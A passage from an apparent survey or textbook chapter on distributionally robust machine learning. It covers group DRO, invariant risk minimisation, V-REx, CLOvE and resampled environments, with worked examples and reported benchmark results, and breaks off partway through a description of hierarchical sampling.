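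Comparing group DRO with ERM only under regularisation overstates group DRO's advantage, because regularisation lowers ERM's accuracy on the worst group. A regularised network can't fit all the training data, and under ERM most of its errors fall on the smallest groups. With early stopping on Waterbirds, ERM's worst-group accuracy was only 7.1% even on the training data.

In a fairer comparison, Sagawa and colleagues tuned the regularisation separately for each method and included a simple alternative that samples every group equally often.

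| Dataset | ERM, average / worst | Equal sampling, average / worst | Group DRO, average / worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 97.0 / 63.7 | 95.1 / 88.0 | 93.5 / 91.4 |
| CelebA | 94.9 / 47.8 | 92.9 / 83.3 | 92.9 / 88.9 |
| MultiNLI | 82.8 / 66.4 | 81.2 / 64.8 | 81.4 / 77.7 |

On the two image datasets, equal sampling achieved more than 85% of group DRO's improvement in the worst group, as would be expected if the least favourable mixture of groups there is close to equal. On MultiNLI, equal sampling did worse than ERM, apparently because it overemphasised the rare group at the expense of the others. Learning the weights instead improved the worst group's result by 13 points.

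Some of the remaining error comes from overfitting to small groups. In the Waterbirds model with a strong penalty, accuracy was 15.4 points lower on test data than on training data for the smallest group, but only 1.0 point lower for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's training loss, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant the developer tunes. With C = 2, the 56 waterbirds on land have about 0.27 added to their loss, so the algorithm gives them more weight. The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy from 84.6% to 90.5% on Waterbirds, while average accuracy fell by 2.9 points. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose by 1.1 points.

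### When the network fits every training example

A network that fits every training example perfectly has zero loss in every group. Any weighted average of those losses is also zero, so the network minimises both the ERM and group DRO objectives. Many parameter settings can do this, and the group weights matter only if they affect which one training reaches.

There is evidence that reweighting methods often have little effect. Byrd and Lipton observed in 2019 that the influence of importance weighting on neural networks fades as training continues. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) proves that in some cases it disappears. The results cover any method that repeatedly assigns weights to the training examples and takes a step to reduce the weighted loss, which includes importance weighting, group DRO and most other kinds of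 DRO.

The proof is easiest to follow for a linear model with squared loss, more parameters than training examples, and linearly independent inputs x₁, …, xₙ. The gradient of the loss on example i is a multiple of xᵢ, so every update adds a linear combination of the training inputs to the parameters. The weights on the examples change which combination is added, but the total change in the parameters always stays in the span of the inputs. Only one point reachable from a given start fits all n examples exactly, so weighted training and ERM from the same start both end there if their training loss goes to zero.

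Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. Linear models trained with ERM, importance weighting and group DRO converged to the same parameters, even with a weak ℓ₂ penalty. A penalty 100 times as strong made the three models differ, but also kept them from fitting the training data.

They extend the result to fully connected neural networks with squared loss, provided the layers are wide enough and the weights settle at positive values. With an ℓ₂ penalty, if the training loss falls below ε, the predictions differ from those of unpenalised ERM by at most an amount of order √ε. For linear classifiers with logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but their direction converges to that of the maximum-margin classifier, whatever the weights. The theory assumes that training continues indefinitely, so it doesn't apply to early stopping.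 It also doesn't exactly describe a network such as ResNet50, and the 17-point gain on Waterbirds under standard training suggests that the weights can still have some influence on such networks.

The same problem threatens balancing penalties that use the training loss. If the loss is zero in every environment, the differences between environments are zero and the penalty vanishes. In the linear case, the proof carries over. For two environments with losses L₁ and L₂, the gradient of the penalty (L₁ − L₂)² is

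2(L₁ − L₂)(∇L₁ − ∇L₂)

which is again a combination of training inputs. A model that reaches zero training loss will therefore end at the ERM solution, however large the penalty. The penalty can make a lasting difference if regularisation or limited capacity keeps the training losses above zero, or if the developer computes it on examples that the model hasn't fitted. New training examples are another way out, because they change the set of points that fit the data. Zhai and colleagues list additional data and a better starting point, such as pretraining on a large dataset, among the promising remedies.

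### A group with noisy labels

Group DRO has the opposite problem when one group's loss can't fall far enough. Suppose that B's labels have random noise with mean zero and variance 2, and that the model can't memorise it. The expected loss on B is then (1 − c)² + 2. B remains the worse group until c reaches 1.5, so the least favourable mixture consists entirely of B, and group DRO minimises B's loss alone by setting c = 1. The losses are 1 on A and 2 on B, compared with 0.25 and 2.25 at c = 0.5. Group DRO has quadrupled A's loss to reduce B's by a ninth.

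Słowik and Bottou describe a realistic version, in which one group's images come from bad cameras. Its loss will always be higher than the others', so it dominates the objective, and small gains on the bad images can come at a large cost to every other group. They argue that better data collection is the ideal solution. Where that isn't possible, they propose subtracting a constant r_g from each group's loss:

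minimise over f: max over g of ( E_{P_g}[ℓ(f(X), Y)] − r_g )

A natural choice for r_g is the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when fit to group g alone. The objective is then the largest regret over the groups, where a group's regret is its loss minus r_g. In the noisy example, r_A = 0 and r_B = 2, so the regrets are c² and (1 − c)², and the solution returns to c = 0.5. Meinshausen and Bühlmann had earlier proposed subtracting the variance of each group's labels, which gives the same solution here because that variance is 0 for A and 2 for B.

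The constants have to be fairly accurate. Underestimating r_B by 0.5 moves the solution to c = 0.75 and more than doubles A's loss, to 0.56, while overestimating it by 0.5 moves the solution to c = 0.25. The best attainable loss is hardest to estimate for small groups, for which group DRO is most useful. To estimate it, Słowik and Bottou suggest training on the group together with down-weighted data from other groups, and choosing the weights that work best on the group's validation data.

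Using regret also means accepting each group's best attainable loss. If that loss is high because the model lacks useful inputs for the group, subtracting it hides the problem. Słowik and Bottou therefore recommend checking each group's best attainable performance before using DRO, since no DRO solution can improve on it.

The constants express how much worse the developer will let the model perform on one group than on another, and mathematics can't determine which constants are fair. Słowik and Bottou prove that any local minimum of the loss on a mixture is also a local minimum of their adjusted problem for some choice of constants. In the original, noiseless example, r_A = 0.01 and r_B = 0.81 make c = 0.1 the best choice, so the ERM solution also solves the adjusted problem for a developer who accepts those losses.

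### Missing or badly chosen groups

Group labels can be expensive, and developers may not know which groups to label. Sagawa and colleagues found in supplementary experiments that worst-group accuracy could stay high even when the groups were imperfect. But Zhou and colleagues show that group DRO can fail when the groups don't match the spurious correlations in the data. If one group contains every picture of a cow, for example, its average loss can be low even when the loss is high on the few cows that stand on beaches. Their group-conditional DRO uses worst-case weights for the examples inside each group as well as for the groups themselves, so it can place more weight on those cows.

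Other methods infer the groups from a first model's mistakes. Just Train Twice, which Evan Liu and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a model briefly with ERM, gives extra weight to the training examples that model misclassified, and trains a second model on the reweighted data. In the noiseless two-input example, ERM's mistakes are exactly the B examples, so the method recovers the right groups. Environment Inference for Invariant Learning, from the same year, instead looks for the split of the data across which the relationship between the first model's predictions and the labels differs most. Both methods depend on the first model having learned the shortcut. Mislabelled examples also look like mistakes, so an error-based group may contain many of the outliers that DORO tries to discard.

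Even correct groups can change internally after training. A hospital may remain a group of its own while its patients grow older. Konti, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty*, therefore place a Wasserstein ball around the data of each group. The worst case chooses both the mixture of groups and a distribution from each group's ball. To make this practical, they replace the radius with a penalty γ on moving examples. For each training example z, the algorithm searches by gradient ascent for an altered example z′ that maximises

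ℓ(f, z′) − γ c(z, z′)

where c(z, z′) is the cost of the move. It then updates the group weights and the model much as in ordinary group DRO, using the altered examples.

They tested the method on census data from 47,621 people, again predicting whether income exceeds $50,000. The six groups combine three racial categories with the two income labels, and the two smallest each make up about 1% of the data. Every level of education was equally common in the training data, while the test data kept the natural proportions of education levels. The table shows the results in per cent over ten runs. The average gives every group equal weight.

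| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 54.7 ± 1.0 | 8.2 ± 2.2 |
| Wasserstein DRO without groups | 51.7 ± 0.4 | 2.9 ± 0.7 |
| Group DRO | 69.5 ± 2.7 | 56.1 ± 3.9 |
| Group DRO with a ball around each group | 71.5 ± 1.1 | 61.3 ± 6.1 |

The extra uncertainty within groups raised worst-group accuracy by five points, but the ranges overlap. Comparison with ERM's 8.2% also makes both figures look better than they are, because each group contains only one label and a coin toss would score about 50% in all six. Konti and colleagues also varied the proportion of highly educated people from 10% to 90%. Worst-group accuracy was about 40–45% for group DRO and 60–63% for their method. This advantage is clearer, but the test covers shifts in only one attribute of one dataset.

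### Choosing training data for language models

Developers of language models have used group DRO to decide how much text to take from each source, such as web pages, books and computer code. In 2023, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues introduced DoReMi, which treats each source as a group. It trains a small reference model, then uses group DRO to train a second small model on the excess of its loss over the reference model's. This excess is a rough estimate of regret, and using it prevents inherently unpredictable text from dominating the objective. DoReMi averages the group weights over the second training run and uses them as the proportions of each source in the data for a much larger model, which is trained in the ordinary way. The larger model therefore trains on a single simulated environment chosen by group DRO. RegMix, introduced in 2024, trains many small models on different mixtures,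 fits a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture, and chooses the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, without optimising for the worst case over groups.

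## Balancing performance across environments and its relation to worst-case training

Group DRO minimises the loss of the worst environment, and the gap between that environment and the others doesn't enter its objective. A balancing penalty makes the gap part of the objective. Suppose the data come in J environments, such as one dataset from each of several hospitals, and let L_e(f) be the average loss of model f in environment e. Balancing methods solve

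minimise over f: Σₑ L_e(f) + λ r(f)

where r(f) is the balancing penalty and λ ≥ 0 sets its strength. With λ = 0, this is ERM with every environment weighted equally. Wald, Feder and colleagues (2021), in *On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization*, use this template to compare penalties, which differ in what they require to be the same everywhere.

### What each penalty holds equal

The simplest penalty is the variance of the losses, which Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, call V-REx:

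r(f) = Var(L₁(f), …, L_J(f))

The variance of the loss across environments equals half the average squared difference in loss between pairs of environments, and it is zero only if the loss is the same in all of them.

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) allows the losses to differ. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, split the model into a representation Φ, which turns the input into features, and a predictor w, which turns the features into an output. They require a single w to be the best possible predictor in every environment:

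minimise over Φ and w: Σₑ L_e(w∘Φ), where w must also minimise each L_e(w∘Φ) for that Φ

For squared error and log-loss, this means E[Y | Φ(X)] is the same in every environment, at least for feature values that occur in all of them. Suppose 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in another. The link between a green background and the label "cow" varies between the sets, so a representation that contains only the background fails the condition, while one that contains only the animal's shape can satisfy it.

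Each constraint is an optimisation problem in its own right, which makes IRM hard to solve. Arjovsky and colleagues therefore propose a substitute called IRMv1, whose penalty is

r(f) = Σₑ ( dL_e(w·f)/dw at w = 1 )²

Here w is a single number that multiplies all the model's outputs. The derivative is zero in an environment if no slight rescaling of the outputs would reduce the loss there.

Wald and colleagues' own penalty, Calibration Loss Over Environments (CLOvE), holds calibration equal. A classifier is calibrated if its probabilities match the actual frequencies, so that 90% of the patients to whom it gives a 90% chance of illness are in fact ill. If the true figure is 85% in one hospital and 95% in another, the classifier probably relies on something whose meaning differs between the two. The penalty is

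r(f) = Σₑ (1/nₑ²) Σᵢⱼ (aᵢ − pᵢ)(aⱼ − pⱼ) K(pᵢ, pⱼ)

where nₑ is the number of examples in environment e, pᵢ is the model's confidence in its answer on example i, and aᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The function K is largest when two confidences are similar. If the model is systematically over- or underconfident at some level of confidence, the products at that level are positive on average and the penalty rises. It is zero only if the classifier is perfectly calibrated in every environment.

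CLOvE and IRM have closely related aims. Wald and colleagues prove that a classifier calibrated in every environment satisfies the IRM condition with its own output as the representation. Conversely, a classifier that satisfies this condition can be calibrated in every environment by suitably relabelling its outputs. Neither property guarantees accuracy, so the objective also includes the ordinary loss. For example, if half the patients in every hospital are ill, a model that always outputs 50% is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish ill patients from healthy ones.

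IRMv1 is weaker than the condition it replaces. In a problem that Kamath and colleagues devised in 2021, the label is 1 or −1 and there are two binary features. The stable feature agrees with the label equally often in every environment, while the unstable feature's rate of agreement varies. IRMv1's penalty is zero for a classifier that uses the unstable feature and has a lower training loss than the stable classifier, so minimising the IRMv1 objective favours it. CLOvE's penalty is zero only for the stable classifier and a constant one.

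### Balancing under pure covariate shift

In the two-input example, suppose that 5% of the inputs are B in one environment and 15% are B in the other. A model that can output a different number for each input has zero loss in both environments, is calibrated and satisfies the IRM condition, so balancing adds nothing to ERM.

With a single output c, the loss in an environment where B has share s is c² + s(1 − 2c). The losses in the two environments are equal only at c = 0.5, so a strong V-REx penalty moves the model's output from 0.1 to 0.5. IRM can't be satisfied because the best single output is 0.05 in one environment and 0.15 in the other, and calibration fails for the same reason. The derivative in IRMv1 is 2c(c − s), which is zero in both environments only at c = 0, where rescaling the output has no effect. A strong IRMv1 penalty therefore moves c the wrong way, to 0, and raises the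 loss on B to 1.

Krueger and colleagues point out that if P(Y|X) never changes, the full input is already an invariant representation, so there is no reason to expect IRM to improve on ERM. IRM and CLOvE address conditional shift, where some features have an unstable relationship with the label. V-REx responds to any shift that makes the losses differ across environments, including a covariate shift that exposes a model's limited capacity.

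### Group DRO with negative weights

V-REx began as a variation on group DRO. Krueger and colleagues also define minimax risk extrapolation, or MM-REx:

minimise over f: max over q of Σₑ q_e L_e(f), with Σₑ q_e = 1 and every q_e ≥ q_min

If q_min is zero, this is group DRO. If q_min is negative, the worst case can subtract some of one environment from another. The maximum has a closed form,

(1 − J q_min) maxₑ L_e(f) + q_min Σₑ L_e(f)

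so a negative q_min puts extra weight on the worst environment and a negative weight on each of the others. As q_min decreases without limit, the objective forces the losses to be equal.

In the example, group DRO can go no further than the environment with 15% B, so its solution is c = 0.15. With q_min = −1, the weights are 2 and −1, and the share of B becomes 2 × 15% − 5% = 25%, so c = 0.25. This extends the trend from 5% to 15% by another ten points. At q_min = −3.5, the share reaches 50% and c reaches 0.5, where the losses are equal. Lowering q_min further doesn't change c. If q_min is below −8.5, the mixture contains more than 100% B and a negative amount of A, so a guarantee over such mixtures partly covers populations that can't exist.

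V-REx can also produce negative weights. Dividing its objective by J gives the average loss plus τ Var(L₁, …, L_J), where τ = λ/J, and the gradient of this is

(1/J) Σₑ [1 + 2τ(L_e − L̄)] ∇L_e

where L̄ is the average of the environment losses. The bracket is the weight on environment e. It turns negative when that environment's loss is more than 1/(2τ) below the average, and training then tries to raise the loss there. With shares of 5% and 15%, V-REx reaches the group DRO solution at τ ≈ 14. Larger values go beyond it, and at τ = 1,000 the solution is c = 0.46.

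Raising the loss in an easy environment can be the only way to remove a shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues built Colored MNIST to show this. The task is to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, with each digit coloured red or green. A green digit has an 80% chance of belonging to the second class in one training environment, 90% in the other, and 10% in the test environment. Because the labels are noisy, a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy, so colour predicts the class better than shape does in training.

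Every mixture of the training environments has a figure between 80% and 90%, so group DRO keeps using colour. The test environment's figure of 10% is outside this range, but weights of 8 and −7 produce it: 8 × 80% − 7 × 90% = 10%. Krueger and colleagues report the following accuracies in per cent.

| Method | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| Group DRO | 88.9 | 22.3 |
| MM-REx | 72.4 | 66.1 |
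| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| V-REx | 71.5 | 68.7 |
| ERM on grey images | 73.5 | 73.0 |

The balancing methods lost about 16 points of training accuracy and gained more than 40 points of test accuracy. Some of these figures rely on tuning with the test environment, so they show what the penalties can do under favourable settings. The shift is also conditional, meaning that the best prediction for the same green digit is different in testing. When only the inputs shift and the model is flexible enough, negative weights have no such shortcut to remove.

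### Random subsamples and the chi-squared penalty

The relationship with DRO becomes exact if the environments are random subsamples of one dataset. Suppose that each environment consists of m examples drawn independently, and hold the model fixed. The average of m independent losses has variance Var(ℓ)/m, where Var(ℓ) is the variance of the loss across individual examples. The expected variance of the environment losses is therefore also Var(ℓ)/m, if the sample variance uses the divisor J − 1. Averaged over the random draws, the V-REx objective is

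E[ℓ] + (τ/m) Var(ℓ)

The formula no longer includes the environments. Balancing performance across random subsamples is the same as penalising the spread of losses across individual examples, and larger subsamples weaken the penalty because they are more alike.

DRO with a chi-squared penalty produces the same expression. Instead of limiting the distributions to a ball, this version allows any reweighting of the examples but charges for its distance from the original data:

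max over w of (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢℓᵢ − γ (1/n) Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1)²

where the weights average one. Write uᵢ = wᵢ − 1, so that the uᵢ average zero. The expression becomes the average loss ℓ̄ plus the average of uᵢ(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄) − γuᵢ². Ignoring for a moment the requirement that weights be non-negative, each term is largest at uᵢ = (ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)/(2γ), and substituting this back gives

ℓ̄ + Var(ℓ)/(4γ)

Setting γ = m/(4τ) turns this into the balancing objective, with weights

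wᵢ = 1 + (2τ/m)(ℓᵢ − ℓ̄)

The two objectives agree as long as all these weights are non-negative, meaning no example's loss is more than m/(2τ) below the average. With τ = 10 and m = 2, for instance, an example with zero loss gets a negative weight once the average loss exceeds 0.1. Minimising the variance penalty then pushes that example's loss up, whereas DRO would give it a weight of zero.

Duchi and Namkoong (2016), in *Variance-based regularization with convex objectives*, prove the corresponding result for a chi-squared ball. In the earlier notation, the worst-case loss over a ball of radius ρ is the average loss plus √(ρ Var(ℓ)), again provided that the implied weights are non-negative. They prove that if the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the equality holds with high probability in large samples for bounded losses. The result interests them partly for computational reasons,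 because a variance penalty can turn a convex problem into one with many local minima, whereas the DRO objective stays convex whenever the loss is convex.

The penalised form has an advantage when training uses small batches. *Large-Scale Methods for Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2020) proves that the variance of the penalised form's gradient estimates shrinks in proportion to the batch size, and constructs cases in which the variance for the ball-constrained form stays large however big the batch is.

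Returning to the example with 10% B in the whole dataset, the variance of the loss is 0.09(1 − 2c)². Writing k = 0.09τ/m, the solution is

c = (0.1 + 2k)/(1 + 4k)

With τ = 10, subsamples of two examples (m = 2) give c = 0.36, while subsamples of 20 give c = 0.16. For m = 2, the weights are about 0.71 on A and 3.57 on B, which raise B's share from 10% to 36%. A chi-squared ball of radius 0.73 and CVaR with α = 0.28 both give the same solution. The amount of robustness therefore depends as much on the size of the subsamples as on the strength of the penalty, and a developer who changes only one of them changes it.

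Like joint DRO, this penalty responds to label noise. It includes both the variance in loss caused by different labels at the same input and the variance across inputs of the average loss at each input, but only the second matters under covariate shift.

The identity depends on how the developer draws and scores the environments. If each environment draws whole classes, or classes in varying proportions, the variance mostly reflects differences between class averages, and the result is closer to DRO over groups. The identity also fails for penalties on AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, because AUC depends on pairs of examples and isn't an average of individual losses. The VarAUC penalty used with resampled environments is one example. The identity doesn't cover penalties that compare whole distributions either, such as the Cramér–von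 Mises distance. The derivation also holds the model fixed while drawing the environments. If a method fits part of the model separately in each environment, errors in those fits add to the variation in the losses, and the variance of the losses needn't equal Var(ℓ)/m.

### When equal losses make everyone worse off

In the noisy version of the example, where B's labels have noise of variance 2, group DRO chooses c = 1, with losses of 1 on A and 2 on B. Treat A and B as two environments and require equal losses:

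c² = (1 − c)² + 2

The solution is c = 1.5, with a loss of 2.25 on both A and B. Both losses are higher than under the group DRO solution, an outcome known as levelling down. MM-REx reaches this solution with a weight of 1.5 on B and −0.5 on A. The negative weight causes the harm because it rewards the model for predicting A badly.

A moderate penalty is less harmful. Here V-REx gives c = (1 + 3τ)/(2 + 2τ), which is 0.5 without a penalty and 1 at τ = 1, where it matches group DRO. Increasing τ up to 1 trades A's loss against B's, but any further increase makes both worse. A developer can detect this by checking whether a stronger penalty still reduces the loss in the worst environment.

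Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't distinguish a poor fit from inherent noise and can force equally bad predictions in every environment. Noise can also make it choose the wrong features. In an example from Arjovsky and colleagues, X₁ has variance σ², the label Y is X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and X₂ is Y plus noise of variance 1. The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. The rule Y = X₁ describes how the label is generated in both environments, so it satisfies the IRM condition, but its mean squared error is 10 in the first and 20 in the second.

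A linear rule aX₁ + bX₂ has an expected squared error of

[(a + b − 1)² + (b − 1)²]σ² + b²

This loss is the same for both values of σ² only if a = 0 and b = 1. Requiring exactly equal losses therefore produces a model that relies on X₂, an effect of the label, and ignores the label's cause. If a later environment changes how X₂ is generated, the error can be arbitrarily large. If instead only the noise in X₂ varies between environments, equal losses require b = 0, and minimising the loss then gives a = 1, which is the causal rule. Krueger and colleagues prove a more general version of this second result for linear models, assuming three different interventions on each input variable and equally noisy labels across environments.

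Their experiments on larger systems of this kind agree with the algebra. When the noise in the effects varied, the mean squared error of the weights on non-causal variables was 0.008 for V-REx and 0.001 for IRM. When the noise in the labels varied instead, the error was 19.2 for V-REx and 0.10 for IRM.

Krueger and colleagues also tried subtracting the label variance from each environment's loss, the correction that Meinshausen and Bühlmann proposed for group DRO. This reduced one error from 19.2 to 1.04 but increased another from 0.008 to 1.42. The likely reason is that the label variance includes variance that a good model can explain, so subtracting it introduces new differences between environments. In the example with X₁ and X₂, the label variances are 20 and 40, but the correction should use the noise variances, which are 10 and 20.

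### Performance when the test environment is unknown

A developer who can't see the test environment has to choose the penalty's strength and timing from training data alone, and results are sensitive to both. In Krueger and colleagues' experiments on Colored MNIST, a penalty applied too early pushed the network towards a constant prediction before it had learned anything useful. A penalty applied too late had little effect because the network had begun to memorise its training examples. With long enough training, ERM minimised the V-REx and IRMv1 penalties without including them in its objective. The best time to increase the penalty was roughly when overfitting began.

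Krueger and colleagues then compared the methods on DomainBed, a set of benchmarks that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz introduced in 2020, and selected models using only data from the training environments. The table gives percentage accuracy on new environments. Colored MNIST is a task of the kind described above, and the other three datasets contain photographs or drawings from several sources.

| Method | Colored MNIST | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome |
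|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 52.0 | 77.4 | 85.7 | 67.5 |
| IRM | 51.8 | 78.1 | 84.4 | 66.6 |
| V-REx | 52.1 | 77.9 | 85.8 | 66.7 |

The large advantage on Colored MNIST disappears, and no method is consistently better than the others. In another test, Krueger and colleagues added covariate shifts to Colored MNIST by changing how often certain digits, classes or shades appeared in each training environment. V-REx beat IRM in all three versions. When they drew 340 random settings for each method under severe shifts, V-REx did better than chance in 4.4% of trials with unbalanced classes, 23.7% with unbalanced digits and 2.0% with unbalanced shades, while IRM never did. This supports the claim that V-REx performs better than IRM under covariate shift, but most random settings did no better than chance, even for V-REx.

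Wald and colleagues propose choosing the best-calibrated model among those whose accuracy on the training environments exceeds a set threshold. They trained 300 models on Colored MNIST, 100 each with ERM, IRM and CLOvE. Average calibration error in the training environments had a correlation of −0.92 with test accuracy, compared with −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty.

They also report much larger gains on WILDS than the DomainBed results would suggest. They used CLOvE to fine-tune the top layers of models they had already trained, and compared it with two corrections that need less computation. Naive calibration pools the validation data and fits a non-decreasing function from the model's outputs to probabilities. Robust calibration chooses this function to minimise the squared error in the worst environment, which is group DRO applied to a single final step. The table gives percentage accuracy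 for models originally trained with ERM. Accuracy is measured on the worst unseen region for the satellite images, on an unseen hospital for Camelyon17 (images of tissue that may contain tumours), and by demographic group for CivilComments.

| Dataset | Original | Naive calibration | Robust calibration | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| Camelyon17 | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
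| CivilComments | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |

On CivilComments, naive calibration accounts for 13.3 of the 16.7 points gained, even though it doesn't balance performance across environments. In a task with two labels, a non-decreasing function can't change the order of the predictions, so it can only move the threshold between the labels. Most of that gain therefore comes from a better threshold. The satellite-image results are the strongest evidence for balancing itself, since naive calibration barely helped there. On Camelyon17, the original accuracy had a standard deviation of 14.4 points across four runs, which makes the nine-point gain less certain.

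### When the environment affects the label

IRM and CLOvE assume that some representation of the input has the same relationship with the label in every environment. Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, study the case where no such representation exists. If hospitals use different criteria to diagnose pneumonia, for example, identical X-rays can receive different diagnoses, so P(Y|X) depends on the environment whatever features the model uses.

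Slavutsky and Blei give up both invariance and the worst case. They assume that training and test environments come from the same population of environments, and they minimise the average risk over it. For a model q that sees only the input, this risk is

E over e and x of KL( p(y|x, e) ‖ q(y|x) )

They prove that it equals the divergence of q from p(y|x), where p(y|x) averages over all possible environments, plus a term that no model can reduce unless it is given the environment. The best model is therefore p(y|x). ERM would also approach p(y|x) with data from enough environments. With data from only a few, it may fit patterns that are specific to the training hospitals and don't hold for patients in general.

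To prevent this, they give each environment its own random intercept, an unknown number γ_e that shifts all its predictions:

E[Y | x, γ_e] = g(β·f(x) + γ_e), with γ_e drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance σ²

Here f is a neural network, β is a vector of weights, and g converts the sum into a prediction, such as a probability. Training fits f, β and σ together by averaging the likelihood of each environment's data over all values of γ_e. In a new environment γ_e is unknown, so the model averages over it again. For two labels and a symmetric g, such as the logistic function, this averaging changes the predicted probability but never the predicted label.

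One of Slavutsky and Blei's simulations shows why removing everything related to the environment can increase error. Each environment has a value e, and the model receives a cause c, which equals e plus noise, and a feature s, which is another noisy copy of e. The label is c + e plus noise. With every variance set to one, the best prediction is c + (c + s)/3, which has an expected squared error of 1.33. The best prediction from c alone is 1.5c, with an error of 1.5. The feature s improves the prediction, even though it has no effect on the label, because it carries information about e. Slavutsky and Blei's model came close to the lowest possible risk in this simulation. When the effect of e also depended on c, and so was no longer a simple shift, their model fell short of the optimum but still outperformed ERM, IRM and V-REx.

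They also ran a version of Colored MNIST in which colour affected the label. The strength of this effect varied between training environments, and its sign reversed in some test environments. The random-intercept model came closest to the best possible accuracy in every test environment and was also the most accurate on unseen hospitals in Camelyon17.

The most detailed results are for four laboratory tests from OGB-MolPCBA, a dataset for predicting from a molecule's structure whether it is active in a test. Each environment is a group of molecules with the same core structure. The table shows the percentage accuracy on unseen groups and its variation across repetitions.

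| Laboratory test | ERM | IRM | CLOvE | V-REx | Random intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 588342 | 81.0 ± 18.8 | 86.2 ± 7.0 | 88.4 ± 3.1 | 80.6 ± 16.3 | 90.8 ± 0.7 |
| 686979 | 79.0 ± 3.6 | 72.1 ± 15.1 | 73.2 ± 9.2 | 72.1 ± 15.8 | 82.8 ± 0.0 |
| 504332 | 64.9 ± 25.2 | 65.3 ± 18.6 | 72.8 ± 21.9 | 66.3 ± 23.1 | 86.6 ± 0.0 |
| 686978 | 65.4 ± 20.4 | 72.7 ± 3.0 | 72.5 ± 4.5 | 69.3 ± 7.9 | 77.1 ± 0.2 |

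The random-intercept model also had the lowest calibration error in all four tests. On test 504332, for example, its error was 0.061, compared with 0.245 for CLOvE and 0.317 for ERM. But its accuracy on two of the tests didn't vary between repetitions, which is what would happen if it predicted the more common label for every molecule. If 86.6% of the molecules in test 504332 have the more common label, a model that always gave that label a probability of 86.6% would have a Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) of 0.116, slightly lower than the random-intercept model's 0.120. The random-intercept model did avoid the erratic and overconfident predictions of the other methods, but without a measure such as AUC, the results don't show that it learned more about which molecules are active.

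Minimising average risk also leaves unusual environments less protected. If one hospital in twenty uses very different diagnostic criteria, it has little effect on the average. A single intercept can't represent a hospital where a symptom has the opposite meaning. Minimising average risk suits a developer who expects many new environments similar to the old ones and cares about overall performance, whereas group DRO suits one who is accountable for performance in the worst environment.

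## Simulated environments drawn by resampling the training data

Balancing penalties need data from several environments, but many developers have only one dataset. Resampling creates environments by drawing many small random subsets of that dataset. This can work because small subsets vary more than large ones. In the two-input example, B makes up 10% of the data. Nearly all random subsets of 1,000 examples contain between 8% and 12% B, but about one in 117 subsets of five examples contains more B than A. If B later becomes the majority, some of these small subsets will have resembled the new population.

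The developer doesn't need to label B or even know that it exists, which is the main advantage over group DRO. But the method only works if resampling produces the right subsets by chance and those subsets then influence the model.

### Recognising people who are absent from the training data

*Class Distribution Shifts in Zero-Shot Learning* (Slavutsky and Benjamini, 2023) applies the idea to zero-shot classification, where the classes at test time are new. In face recognition, for example, each person is a class, and the system has to recognise people whose photographs were not in its training data. Slavutsky and Benjamini treat this as a verification task, in which the system decides whether two photographs show the same person.

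A neural network turns each photograph into a list of numbers called a representation, and the distance d between two representations measures how different the photographs are. Training minimises the contrastive loss

y d² + (1 − y) max(0, m − d)²

where y is 1 if the two photographs show the same person and 0 if they don't. The first term pulls photographs of the same person together, and the second pushes different people apart until their distance reaches the margin m. The measure of success is the AUC, which here is the probability that a same-person pair is closer together than a different-person pair.

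The shift comes from an attribute of the classes, such as hair colour. For example, 80% of the people in the training data might be blond, but only 10% of the people who later use the system. The distribution of photographs of each person stays the same. The developer doesn't know which attribute will shift, so they can't reweight the data by hair colour. The shift is a covariate shift in the pairs if the photographs reveal the attribute, and may otherwise be a conditional shift.

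### Why ordinary training favours the majority's features

Slavutsky and Benjamini use a model with two types of class, majority and minority, to explain the problem. Each class has a centre, and its data points scatter around that centre with the same variance in every coordinate. The coordinates form three blocks, the first of which separates classes of both types fairly well. The second separates majority classes very well and minority classes poorly, and the third does the reverse.

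In the simulations, points vary around their class centre with variance 1. The centres have variance 1 in the shared block, 2 in the block that suits their type and 0.1 in the block that doesn't. Two points from the same class have an expected squared difference of 2 in any coordinate. If 90% of classes are of the majority type, two points from different classes have an expected squared difference of 5.62 in each coordinate of the majority's block, 4 in the shared block and 2.58 in the minority's block. ERM therefore benefits most from using the majority's block. If the proportions of the two types are reversed at test time, the 5.62 and the 2.58 swap, while the shared block stays at 4.

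Slavutsky and Benjamini prove a version of this for representations that only rescale each coordinate. If the majority's and minority's blocks are of similar size, the best solution for the training distribution gives the majority's block at least as much total weight as the minority's. When one block has ten coordinates and the other has five, the larger one gets priority whatever the mix of types. The model is too simple to avoid this, since one set of weights has to serve both types. The proof shows how ERM can fail, but it does not show that ERM must fail, because a flexible network could in principle treat the two types differently.

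### Sampling classes first and pairs second

Ordinary training draws pairs from the whole dataset. Slavutsky and Benjamini use hierarchical sampling instead. At each training step, they build n environments as follows:

1. Draw k classes at random, without replacement.
2. For each of these classes, draw r pairs of points from within the class.
3. For each class, draw another r pairs that combine one of its points with a point from another class in the same environment.

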